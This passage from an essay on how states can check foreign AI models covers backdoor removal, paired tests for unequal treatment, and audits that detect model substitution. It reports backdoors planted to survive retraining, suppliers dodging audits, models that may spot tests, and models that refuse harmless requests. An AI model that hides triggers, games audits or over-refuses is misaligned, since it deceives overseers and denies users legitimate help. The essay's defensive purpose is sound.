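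A state will rarely have labelled examples of triggers before an attack, and Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. But the known cryptographic backdoors all require control over something else, such as the random numbers or the weights, and the supplier has that control.

A producer state has used this kind of asymmetry before. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST approved and that turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor from the National Security Agency.

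### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A state does not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can make any backdoor harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The paper illustrates the method with a program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. If an attacker has made the program get one particular sum wrong, the program almost never receives that sum, only scrambled versions of it. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

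This works because addition lets the user split one question into random questions and combine their answers to get the original answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks in which the true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. The method works without access to the weights, so even a customer of a closed service could use it. A tax authority might be able to protect a simple fraud-scoring model this way. But there is no obvious way to split a request for a legal opinion into random requests and reassemble the answers.

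A cruder method is to add random noise to every input to try to disrupt the trigger. For text, another model might reword each request, which would break up a trigger that is a fixed phrase but not one defined by meaning. The 2022 paper shows that noise can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change the attacker will make to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

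A state with the weights could also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further on its own data. But the same paper proves that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and is unchanged by ordinary further training. The lack of change would at least look suspicious to whoever is training the network.

### Checking the training run

A state could ask the supplier to prove that it trained the model properly, instead of inspecting the finished model. Cryptographic methods let one party prove to another that it carried out a calculation correctly, without the other repeating the work. A proof of training would also have to cover the random numbers used, because the white-box backdoors of 2022 and 2026 can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers,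 the supplier could prove it drew them fairly, or several servers could draw them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

All of this has to be in place before training starts, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. Producing the proof also takes the supplier considerably more work than the training itself. More fundamentally, the approach suits a customer who chooses the data and the training method and only hires someone else's computers. A dependent state also buys the supplier's expertise, and the supplier usually keeps both the method and the data secret. A valid proof would also not show whether the data was clean. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, a model trained on it exactly as the supplier claimed would still learn the backdoor.

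The state cannot repeat the training run itself, even if the supplier hands over everything. If a frontier run used 100,000 chips for 73 days, as long as South Korea's A.X K1 took, the Korean cluster of 1,536 similar chips would need 13 years to repeat it, and the model would be long obsolete by then.

Spot checks would take less computing. The supplier could save the weights at regular intervals, and an auditor could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they lead to the same result. But if the supplier tampered with the weights in only one stretch, an auditor who reruns 1% of the stretches has a 1% chance of picking it. The auditor would also need the supplier's data and code, and hardware similar enough for the results to match.

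### Comparing the answers of rival models

A method that needs nothing from the training run is more useful to a dependent state. Kalai and colleagues combine several models so that a corrupted one has little influence, even if no one knows which one it is. The idea is to accept an answer only if other models could plausibly have given it too.

With one American and one Chinese model, the procedure would work like this. The system picks one of the two at random and has it write an answer. It then calculates how likely each model was to produce exactly that answer, and accepts it with probability

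smaller of the two likelihoods ÷ average of the two.

Suppose a backdoored model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time when it sees its trigger, and the honest model would give the same answer one time in a million. When that answer comes up, the system accepts it about once in 450,000 times, so the chance that any one attempt ends in the harmful answer is one in a million, the same as with the honest model alone. If the system rejects an answer, it tries again, up to a set number of rounds, and if it accepts nothing, it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that, with a limit of ten rounds, the total chance of a harmful answer is at most ten times the honest model's. That limit is one in 100,000 if this is the only harmful answer the honest model could give.

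The guarantee holds even if no test could detect the backdoor, and the state does not have to decide which supplier to trust. However, either model can block an answer by giving a different one. Preventing this requires at least three models, with a majority uncompromised. Since frontier models come from only two countries, at least two of the three would come from the same country, whose government could compel both suppliers.

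Honest models often disagree as well. There are many good ways to write a paragraph, and two language models may assign very different likelihoods to the same one, so the system would often decline to answer. It should do better on short answers, such as whether to flag a tax return, and an official could handle the cases where the models disagree. The method also needs the exact likelihood of any given answer. A state can calculate this for open-weight models on its own hardware, but a closed service may not reveal it.

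Comparing models also works only if any backdoors in them are independent of one another. A supplier can plant a backdoor only in its own model, but an outsider who puts poisoned documents on the public web may reach every developer that collects those pages. Two rival models could then have the same backdoor and agree on the harmful answer, so a state that compares models still has reason to scan each one for crude triggers.

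## Testing whether a model treats a country's citizens as it treats others

A state has a better chance of measuring how a model treats its citizens than of proving the model has no backdoor, because testers can make the same request on behalf of two people and compare the answers.

### What equal treatment means

A model behaves consistently if its answers to a request have the same quality, safety and candour when only the user's nationality, language, location or institution changes. Quality means the answer is correct and usable. Safety means the model refuses the same dangerous requests for everyone and helps with the same harmless ones. Candour means it tells one user what it would tell another. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) measured something close to candour in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by looking for questions that a model answered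 correctly for some users but not for others.

Some answers should differ by country. A Kenyan who asks about income tax, for example, needs Kenyan rates. Testers can leave such questions out, or they can grade each answer against the law of the place concerned. *Place Matters* (2025) uses the second method. The model must cite the exact passage of law it relies on, and a person finds the passage and checks the model's summary against it. Testers can then compare how often the model invents law for Sydney and for Toronto.

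A difference between two groups can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate discrimination | A supplier trains a model to write weaker code for one country's ministries | Stop using the model and confront the supplier |
| Legal restriction | A supplier blocks users in one country, or reserves a model for certain nationalities | Negotiate with the producer state, or use another model |
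| Political slant | A model repeats one government's position on a disputed territory | Keep the model away from such subjects, or retrain it and test again |
| Weakness in a language | A model misunderstands medical questions in Yoruba | Pay for better training data, or translate the questions first |

Legal restrictions are the easiest to recognise, because suppliers normally publish them and blocked users know they are blocked. The other three causes can look alike in a test. A bad answer to a Yoruba speaker may come from malice or from a shortage of Yoruba text, and test scores alone won't show which.

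### How a paired test works

Testers begin with a set of requests that resemble the work the state wants the model to do, and write a matching version of each one for every group. Literal translation is often not enough. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore with Kenya, South Korea, Canada and others, for which the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Canada graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants living under Canadian law in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so there was nothing wrong with helping.

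The two versions of a test request should differ in only one marker, such as the language or the agency's nationality. If a test compares an American agency's request in English with a Korean agency's request in Korean, nobody can tell whether the language or the agency caused a difference in the responses. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, a project of the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of 670 dangerous requests, combining each language with American and with Korean institutions. A weakness in Korean should appear in both Korean-language versions, while hostility to Korean institutions should also appear in English.

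The comparison group should also be given a country, because a request with no user description differs in more than the country. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave models harmless requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time", along with a user profile that named one of 193 countries. Without a profile, Llama 3.1-8B mentioned a place in 0.04% of its answers. This rose to as much as 31.7% when the profile named a country, and to as much as 2.9% when it gave the location as "Unknown". A tester who compares "a user in Kenya" with no description is therefore measuring the effect of adding a profile as well as the effect of the country, and should compare Kenya with Denmark or Peru instead.

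A model's output is partly random, so testers send each request several times. They should also send the two groups' requests in a random order, so that a change to the service halfway through affects both groups equally.

Graders shouldn't know which group an answer belongs to. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) hid the models' names and shuffled 2,520 answers before a bilingual grader read them. A second person regraded 150 of the answers. Blinding is harder when the groups write in different languages, because the grader can tell the groups apart by language.

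Finally, testers have to allow for the number of comparisons. If they compare 100 nationalities with a baseline and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they should expect about five false alarms from a perfectly fair model. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested 14 models for an interaction between language and institutions. Three appeared to have one, but only two still did after the correction.

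### How many answers a test needs

The number depends mainly on how small a difference the state wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of answers in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faulty answers. The factor 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. A fair model sets off a false alarm 5% of the time (the significance level), and the test catches a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time (its power).

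A state needs about 410 answers per group to tell a fault rate of 19% from one of 27.2%, and about 8,150 to tell 5% from 6%. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises both numbers. With 100 comparisons, the 410 becomes about 980.

The formula treats every answer as independent. Matched requests can reduce the number needed, because a hard task counts against both groups. Repeating a task can't replace using varied tasks. If the model happens to respond oddly to the word "Kenya" in one task, sending that task five times counts the same oddity five times.

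Most of the expense is in the grading. At five minutes an answer, a person would need about 1,360 hours to grade the 16,300 answers in the second example, so testers usually use another AI model as the judge. If the judge mislabels 9% of sound answers and 9% of faulty ones, a real gap of ten percentage points shrinks to 8.2, which is tolerable. A judge that is less reliable in one language than another is a much worse problem, because it can make a gap appear where none exists. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. The most common reason was that a model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by taking a majority vote among three judges, one each from a Korean, an American and a Chinese developer.

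### CrowdStrike's test of code for sensitive clients

The American security company CrowdStrike ran a test that a ministry would want before letting a foreign model write software. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for some clients than for others. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so that no filter in DeepSeek's own app could affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and added an irrelevant description of the client, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They sent each task five times in each of 121 configurations, including one with no client, which gave 250 answers per configuration and 30,250 in total. An AI judge scored the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, measured against a human grader.

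DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions named no client, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike calls almost 50%. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code, followed by a one-line refusal.

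The Tibetan figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 250 answers per group, a test would miss a difference of this size about 40% of the time. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising among 120 comparisons with the baseline. CrowdStrike describes the effects of mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong as statistically significant, but does not say which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The baseline also had no client, and Col and Chan's results suggest that a client somewhere else would have been a fairer comparison. The overall pattern is more persuasive than the Tibetan figure alone, because the subjects that made the code worse are ones the Chinese government is known to be sensitive about.

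The researchers doubt that DeepSeek trained its model to sabotage anyone's code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote. They lack the information to check this. If they are right, a legal requirement meant to produce a political slant also damaged software security, where nobody would look for it. They did not test Kenya or Norway, but either country could repeat the experiment with the names of its own ministries.

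### Political slant

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, has tested Chinese models for political narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. In one dataset, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the V3.1 model agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. A state could detect a gap of that size with about 245 answers in each language.

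CAISI later put an expanded set of questions to a model from Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry in Chile that tested only in Spanish would have missed almost all of this agreement.

These evaluations come from a rival producer state. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, the American commerce secretary said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That warning applies equally to a dependent state using American models. The published scores measure agreement with Chinese narratives, and there is no matching score for American ones. Other states also cannot count on CAISI to keep measuring this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers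 capability and cost but gives no score for political narratives.

Smaller countries have started to run or pay for their own tests. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about atrocities in Bucha vaguely and added, unasked, that China had consistently supported peace. It also describes an audit by Policy Genome that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results give Estonia, which has many Russian speakers, a reason to test DeepSeek further in Russian.

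Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded a broader study, *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues. They tested original Chinese models and models that other developers had built on them, from ten companies, and found none entirely free of official Chinese guidance. The slant often appeared in answers to bland questions. When asked about China's international reputation, several of Alibaba's Qwen models listed overwhelmingly positive points. Some models retrained to remove the slant showed it again when a sensitive question contained a typing error. The study was qualitative and gives no rates, but it shows why a test limited to famous forbidden subjects such as Tiananmen Square would be too easy to pass.

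Findings differ on whether the language of a prompt changes a model's answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, based on more than 100 prompts to DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie on about 30 topics. The choice of questions may explain the conflict with CAISI, or the products may have filters that the downloaded models lack. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Their makers had no obvious reason to want this, so the Chinese text in the training data is a more likely cause than intent.

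### Differences by language

Safety training often works less well outside English. *LSR* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to a small Llama model in each of six languages. It counted no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog together, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 800 tries. But only five of the unsafe answers were in Tagalog, too few for a Philippine ministry to draw a firm conclusion from its own language alone. States whose languages have similar problems can draw firmer conclusions by pooling their results.

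A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the model didn't understand the requests. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), harmful requests to GPT-4o mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. Another model, Aya 101, looked much safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because it understood little Yoruba. Testers therefore have to measure comprehension as well as safety.

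English isn't always the safest language either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Lee and colleagues found that 12 of 14 models gave less harmful answers to requests translated from English into Korean, though they had expected Korean to weaken the models' safeguards. This was partly because the testers had refined their tricks on American models in English, and the tricks worked less well in translation. When the team asked for the same things without the tricks, the five open-weight models from global developers complied more often in Korean than in English, and the closed ones complied less often.

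This caution also meant that Korean users had more harmless requests refused, in some cases at about double the English rate. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B almost never complied with harmful requests, but it also refused a high share of harmless ones in every language. Such a model would score very well on a test that included only harmful requests.

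### Differences by nationality and place

Fewer studies have varied nationality while keeping the language fixed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave three 2024 models two sets of multiple-choice questions, adding a short biography of the user to each question. Among highly educated users, Claude Opus was significantly less accurate for Iranians on both sets, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference between Americans, Iranians and Chinese. The gaps grew when the biographies described people with little education. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users who were not native English speakers, against 3.6% when it had no biography. It also refused to answer some questions about topics such as nuclear power and anatomy for less educated Iranians and Russians, but answered the same questions for other users. These models are long out of date, but the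 test design is still useful, and the results suggest that a test using only well-educated fictional citizens will miss much of the unequal treatment.

The language of a question also affects which country's rules a model applies. Wang and Suresh asked seven American and Chinese models 60 questions on topics such as taxes, pensions and labour law, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models applied American rules to 74.5% of the English questions and Chinese rules to 53.3% of the Chinese ones. A Nigerian or a New Zealander who asks in English may therefore get an answer that is wrong for their country. This is among the easiest faults to fix, since a ministry can state the country in its standing instructions to the model. It should then run the paired test again, because Col and Chan found that naming a country also changes answers that have nothing to do with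 geography.

### What the model can see that the testers did not vary

The main objection to paired testing is that the model, or the service around it, may treat testers differently from citizens, because a few thousand matched requests from a single account look like a test. Banerjee and Aarne warn that even plain bias becomes much harder to detect once a model can scheme.

Even an honest system receives information that testers forget to vary. A closed service has access to the country of the account, the network address, the payment details and often the user's earlier conversations. Testers in Geneva who type "I live in Nairobi" change only the text of the prompt.

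Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how much such context matters. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, all in the United States, to paste set questions into their own accounts and return the answers. When asked for company recommendations, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through a plain connection with no user history, but 35% of the time in real users' accounts. Answers to factual questions also varied more in real accounts. A state could recruit its own citizens and a matched group abroad in the same way, but the more the answers vary, the more people it would need.

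The model might still detect from the set questions that it is being tested. To avoid this, a state could, with its officials' permission, copy a random sample of the requests they had already made in their work, along with the answers. After both governments had removed anything secret, a partner government would send the same requests from its own accounts, and graders would compare the two sets of answers blind. The model would have answered the first country's officials with no sign that anyone would check, so discrimination would stay hidden only if the model answered the partner just as badly. The partner should send its requests soon after the originals, because an update to the service in between could look like discrimination.

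Testing on real traffic can detect treatment that affects many people, but not a behaviour aimed at one minister. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant in a speech model a behaviour that only one person's natural voice triggers. Test results also apply only to the model tested, which a supplier can replace without telling anyone.

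## Checking that the model in use is the model that was tested

A ministry that uses a remote service has to keep checking that its officials are getting the model it tested. Inspectors of telecom equipment do something similar when they compare the code they examined with the code the manufacturer ships.

A supplier could save money by sending one country's traffic to a weaker model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways. The supplier could store the weights at lower precision (quantisation), drop part of a long document, cut short the model's hidden reasoning, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. It could also change its filters or its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request.

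Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that it sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went undetected for weeks. Other changes are deliberate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

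### Comparing answers with a reference

An outside auditor can look for such changes by comparing the service's answers with a reference's answers to the same prompts. The reference is a copy the auditor trusts if the model is open-weight, or the same service at an earlier date if it is closed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a way to do this with few answers.

Answers vary at random, so the auditor has to ask whether the two sets differ from each other more than the answers within each set do. Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

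MMD = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. To find out how large the MMD could be by chance, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random sets, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

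The test by Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each and at most 50 tokens per answer. Its median power against quantised and watermarked models was 77.4%. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but detected swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. In the summer of 2024, they used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) serving Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published.

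*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers an alternative to this test for auditors who can run a trusted copy of the model. It checks where the service's answer ranks in likelihood among many answers from the copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined Gao and colleagues' test with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies known models from their answers, to check unofficial resellers. It found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed statistically from the official model. But it warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts that the auditor sampled.

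A dishonest supplier can also try to evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers suppliers that recognise test questions or randomly mix answers from a cheaper model with those from the right one. If the cheaper model writes one answer in ten, the MMD falls to a hundredth of its full value, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. At Gao and colleagues' prices, that would still cost less than $100.

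### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with each token they produce. These numbers carry much more information than the token itself. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. The numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together, so they average over repeated queries and calculate

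S = average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability now|.

Shuffling the queries again shows how large a value chance could produce.

They tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, with ten queries on each side of every comparison. An altered model scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Gao and colleagues' test, the figure was 67% on the same models. Token tracking could detect a single step of further training, but it had more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model. Querying a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

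Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

Only 23% of the endpoints researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, and a supplier can stop returning them. A one-token query also cannot reveal a filter that acts on finished answers, or a router that sends long legal questions to a different model.

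### Hashes and attestation

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A state that runs an open-weight model can hash the file when it tests the model, then hash it again each time it loads the model and check that the two match. This takes very little computation and requires no trust in the supplier. The hash covers only that file, so the state should also hash the software that runs the model, its settings and the system prompt.

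A hash from a remote service is much weaker evidence, because the supplier can send the correct hash while running a different file. Attestation is meant to solve this problem. In confidential computing, a processor protects a program's memory even from the operator of the machine. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those recorded during the test. If the hashes cover the weights, a supplier can identify a closed model without revealing it.

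Attestation needs far less extra computing than a cryptographic proof because the model runs much as usual. But it requires particular hardware, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Suppliers are also still working out how to apply it. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a scheme in which a server releases keys only to machines whose start-up measurements match. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published the scheme in June 2025 and called it a sketch.

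The customer has to trust the chip manufacturer, because whoever controls the manufacturer's root keys can falsely certify what a machine is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a state that worries about the US government compelling its AI supplier should also worry about it compelling the chip maker. Chinese chips would raise the same problem with the Chinese government.

The customer also has to trust everyone with physical access to the machines. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment are enough to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protections. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also used the attack to break Nvidia's attestation, which relies on those processors. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers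 such physical attacks out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, and noze notes that Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee.

These exclusions may be acceptable to a company that mainly fears remote hackers, but they are a serious problem for a dependent state. One of the state's main suspects is the supplier, which may own the building that houses the machines.

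Even perfect attestation would show only which model ran, not whether it is benign, because the chip will sign a backdoored model's hash like any other.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Anyone who has the weights can check a service by rerunning some of its requests and comparing the results. The results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations varies with the load on the server. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times with random token choice switched off and produced 80 different answers. A checker therefore has to tell harmless rounding differences from a real change.

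In *TOPLOC* (2025), the supplier records the largest values in the network's final hidden layer and sends them with the answer. The checker recalculates those values and accepts the answer if the differences stay below set thresholds. Karvonen and colleagues object that the thresholds are too coarse to detect quantisation. More seriously, a supplier could write any text it liked, run that text through the correct model and send values that match.

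DiFR checks the choice of words as well. To choose a token, a model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the supplier and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. For each token in the answer, the checker calculates

divergence = highest noisy score in the checker's run − noisy score of the token that the supplier sent.

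This is zero when the two agree, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in the tests. With 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from one with weights cut to four bits. It had more difficulty detecting a slight increase in randomness when the two sides used different chips.

The supplier does no extra computing. The checker has to run the model, but it can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer. If the checker picks 300 answers at random after the supplier has sent them, and the check detects every substitution, the checker has a 95% chance of catching a supplier that substitutes 1% of its answers.

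A state that rents an open-weight model from a foreign host can do this check itself. It doesn't need a shared seed if it turns off random sampling when it queries the model. A state that uses a closed model can't do the check because it lacks the weights and the hidden parts of the prompt. Someone with access to both would have to check on its behalf, and the state would have to trust them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

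A zero-knowledge proof could make a trusted checker unnecessary. The supplier publishes a cryptographic commitment, which, like a hash, ties it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the model with those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Making the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

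Given how much computing each proof takes, a ministry might ask for proofs of a random 1% of its answers, chosen after the answers arrive. This would increase the total computing by about 72%. The ministry should also ask for proofs during its original tests. If later proofs use the same commitment, they refer to the weights the ministry tested.

The customer no longer has to trust the supplier or the chip maker, but it must trust the cryptography and the software. Anthropic proved the protocol's main properties with a computer proof assistant, but it does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. The code is public, so a state with good cryptographers could review all three.

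Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the text. It does not check random token choice or detect when the supplier has cut an answer short. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole answer, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But the proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely, so Sable suits only open-weight models.

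Both systems also prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable to prove exactly. In Solberg's test on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, this version's most likely token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. The supplier would have to serve this version, and the state would have to test it too.

Researchers are trying to reduce the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds to prove one inference of a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM. Song's FlashProve-Next also samples, and it lets the supplier keep its normal software. But with its default settings, a supplier could skip almost half of the computation, or replace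 almost half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

### A monitoring routine for a ministry

A ministry that uses a closed model through a service abroad can still monitor the service with the statistical tests, even if the supplier offers neither attestation nor proofs.

The contract should specify a fixed version of the model and require the supplier to announce changes in advance. The ministry records the version, the region and all settings. While it runs its main tests, including the paired tests by nationality, it also collects baseline answers. It writes 500 short prompts that resemble its officials' real requests and sends each one 40 times, mixed in with the test requests so that the baseline and the test results come from the same model. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, 20,000 answers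 of up to 50 tokens would cost about $13.

Every day, a program picks 25 of the 500 prompts at random and sends each one ten times, at irregular hours, from ordinary staff accounts in each region where the ministry works. Changing the prompts makes it harder for the supplier to recognise them or store answers. The program compares the 250 new answers with the baseline using Gao and colleagues' test. This costs about 16 cents a day.

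Because the test runs every day, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year for an unchanged service, and staff would soon stop paying attention. A 1% threshold would produce three or four. After each alarm, the ministry can run a larger test, also at the 1% level, that sends 25 other prompts 40 times each. An unchanged service would fail both tests only about once in 27 years. The stricter threshold misses more real changes on any given day, but the test is repeated daily, so a lasting change can still be caught later. Even if the test catches a change only half the time, the chance of missing it for a whole week is below 1%.

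If the service returns log probabilities, the program also sends the letter "x" every hour. Chauvin and colleagues compare each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it. They raise an alarm when S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The ministry should also compare each day's readings with the original baseline, because a series of small changes could stay below the threshold every time.

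A confirmed alarm may have a harmless cause, such as new chips or software. The ministry should ask the supplier what happened, but it usually cannot check the answer. Whatever the supplier says, the ministry should move sensitive work off the service and repeat its main tests. If the service changes as often as the average endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the ministry will have to do this about once a year. The routine will probably miss a change that affects one request in a thousand, or one that affects only one official.

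The ministry should treat an announced update as a new model. Officials stay on the old version while testers repeat the main tests on the new one and collect a new baseline, so the contract should keep both versions available long enough for this. If an urgent security fix doesn't allow any overlap, the new version can take over routine work at once, and sensitive work can wait until the tests are finished.

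## Audits by independent bodies and other governments

A ministry's own monitoring can show that a service has changed, but not who changed it or what happened during training. The supplier's records might, since they cover which documents went into the training data, which employees could alter the weights, and what its own testers found before release. Suppliers won't open these records to every customer, but they might open them to an auditor whose conclusions many customers can use.

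An auditor with a closed model's weights can run white-box tests that its customers can't, and one with the training data can search it for poisoned documents. Access logs and staff interviews can show whether one executive could have replaced the weights without anyone noticing. An audit reveals much less about whether access to the model will continue, because that depends on future decisions.

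### What an auditor would examine

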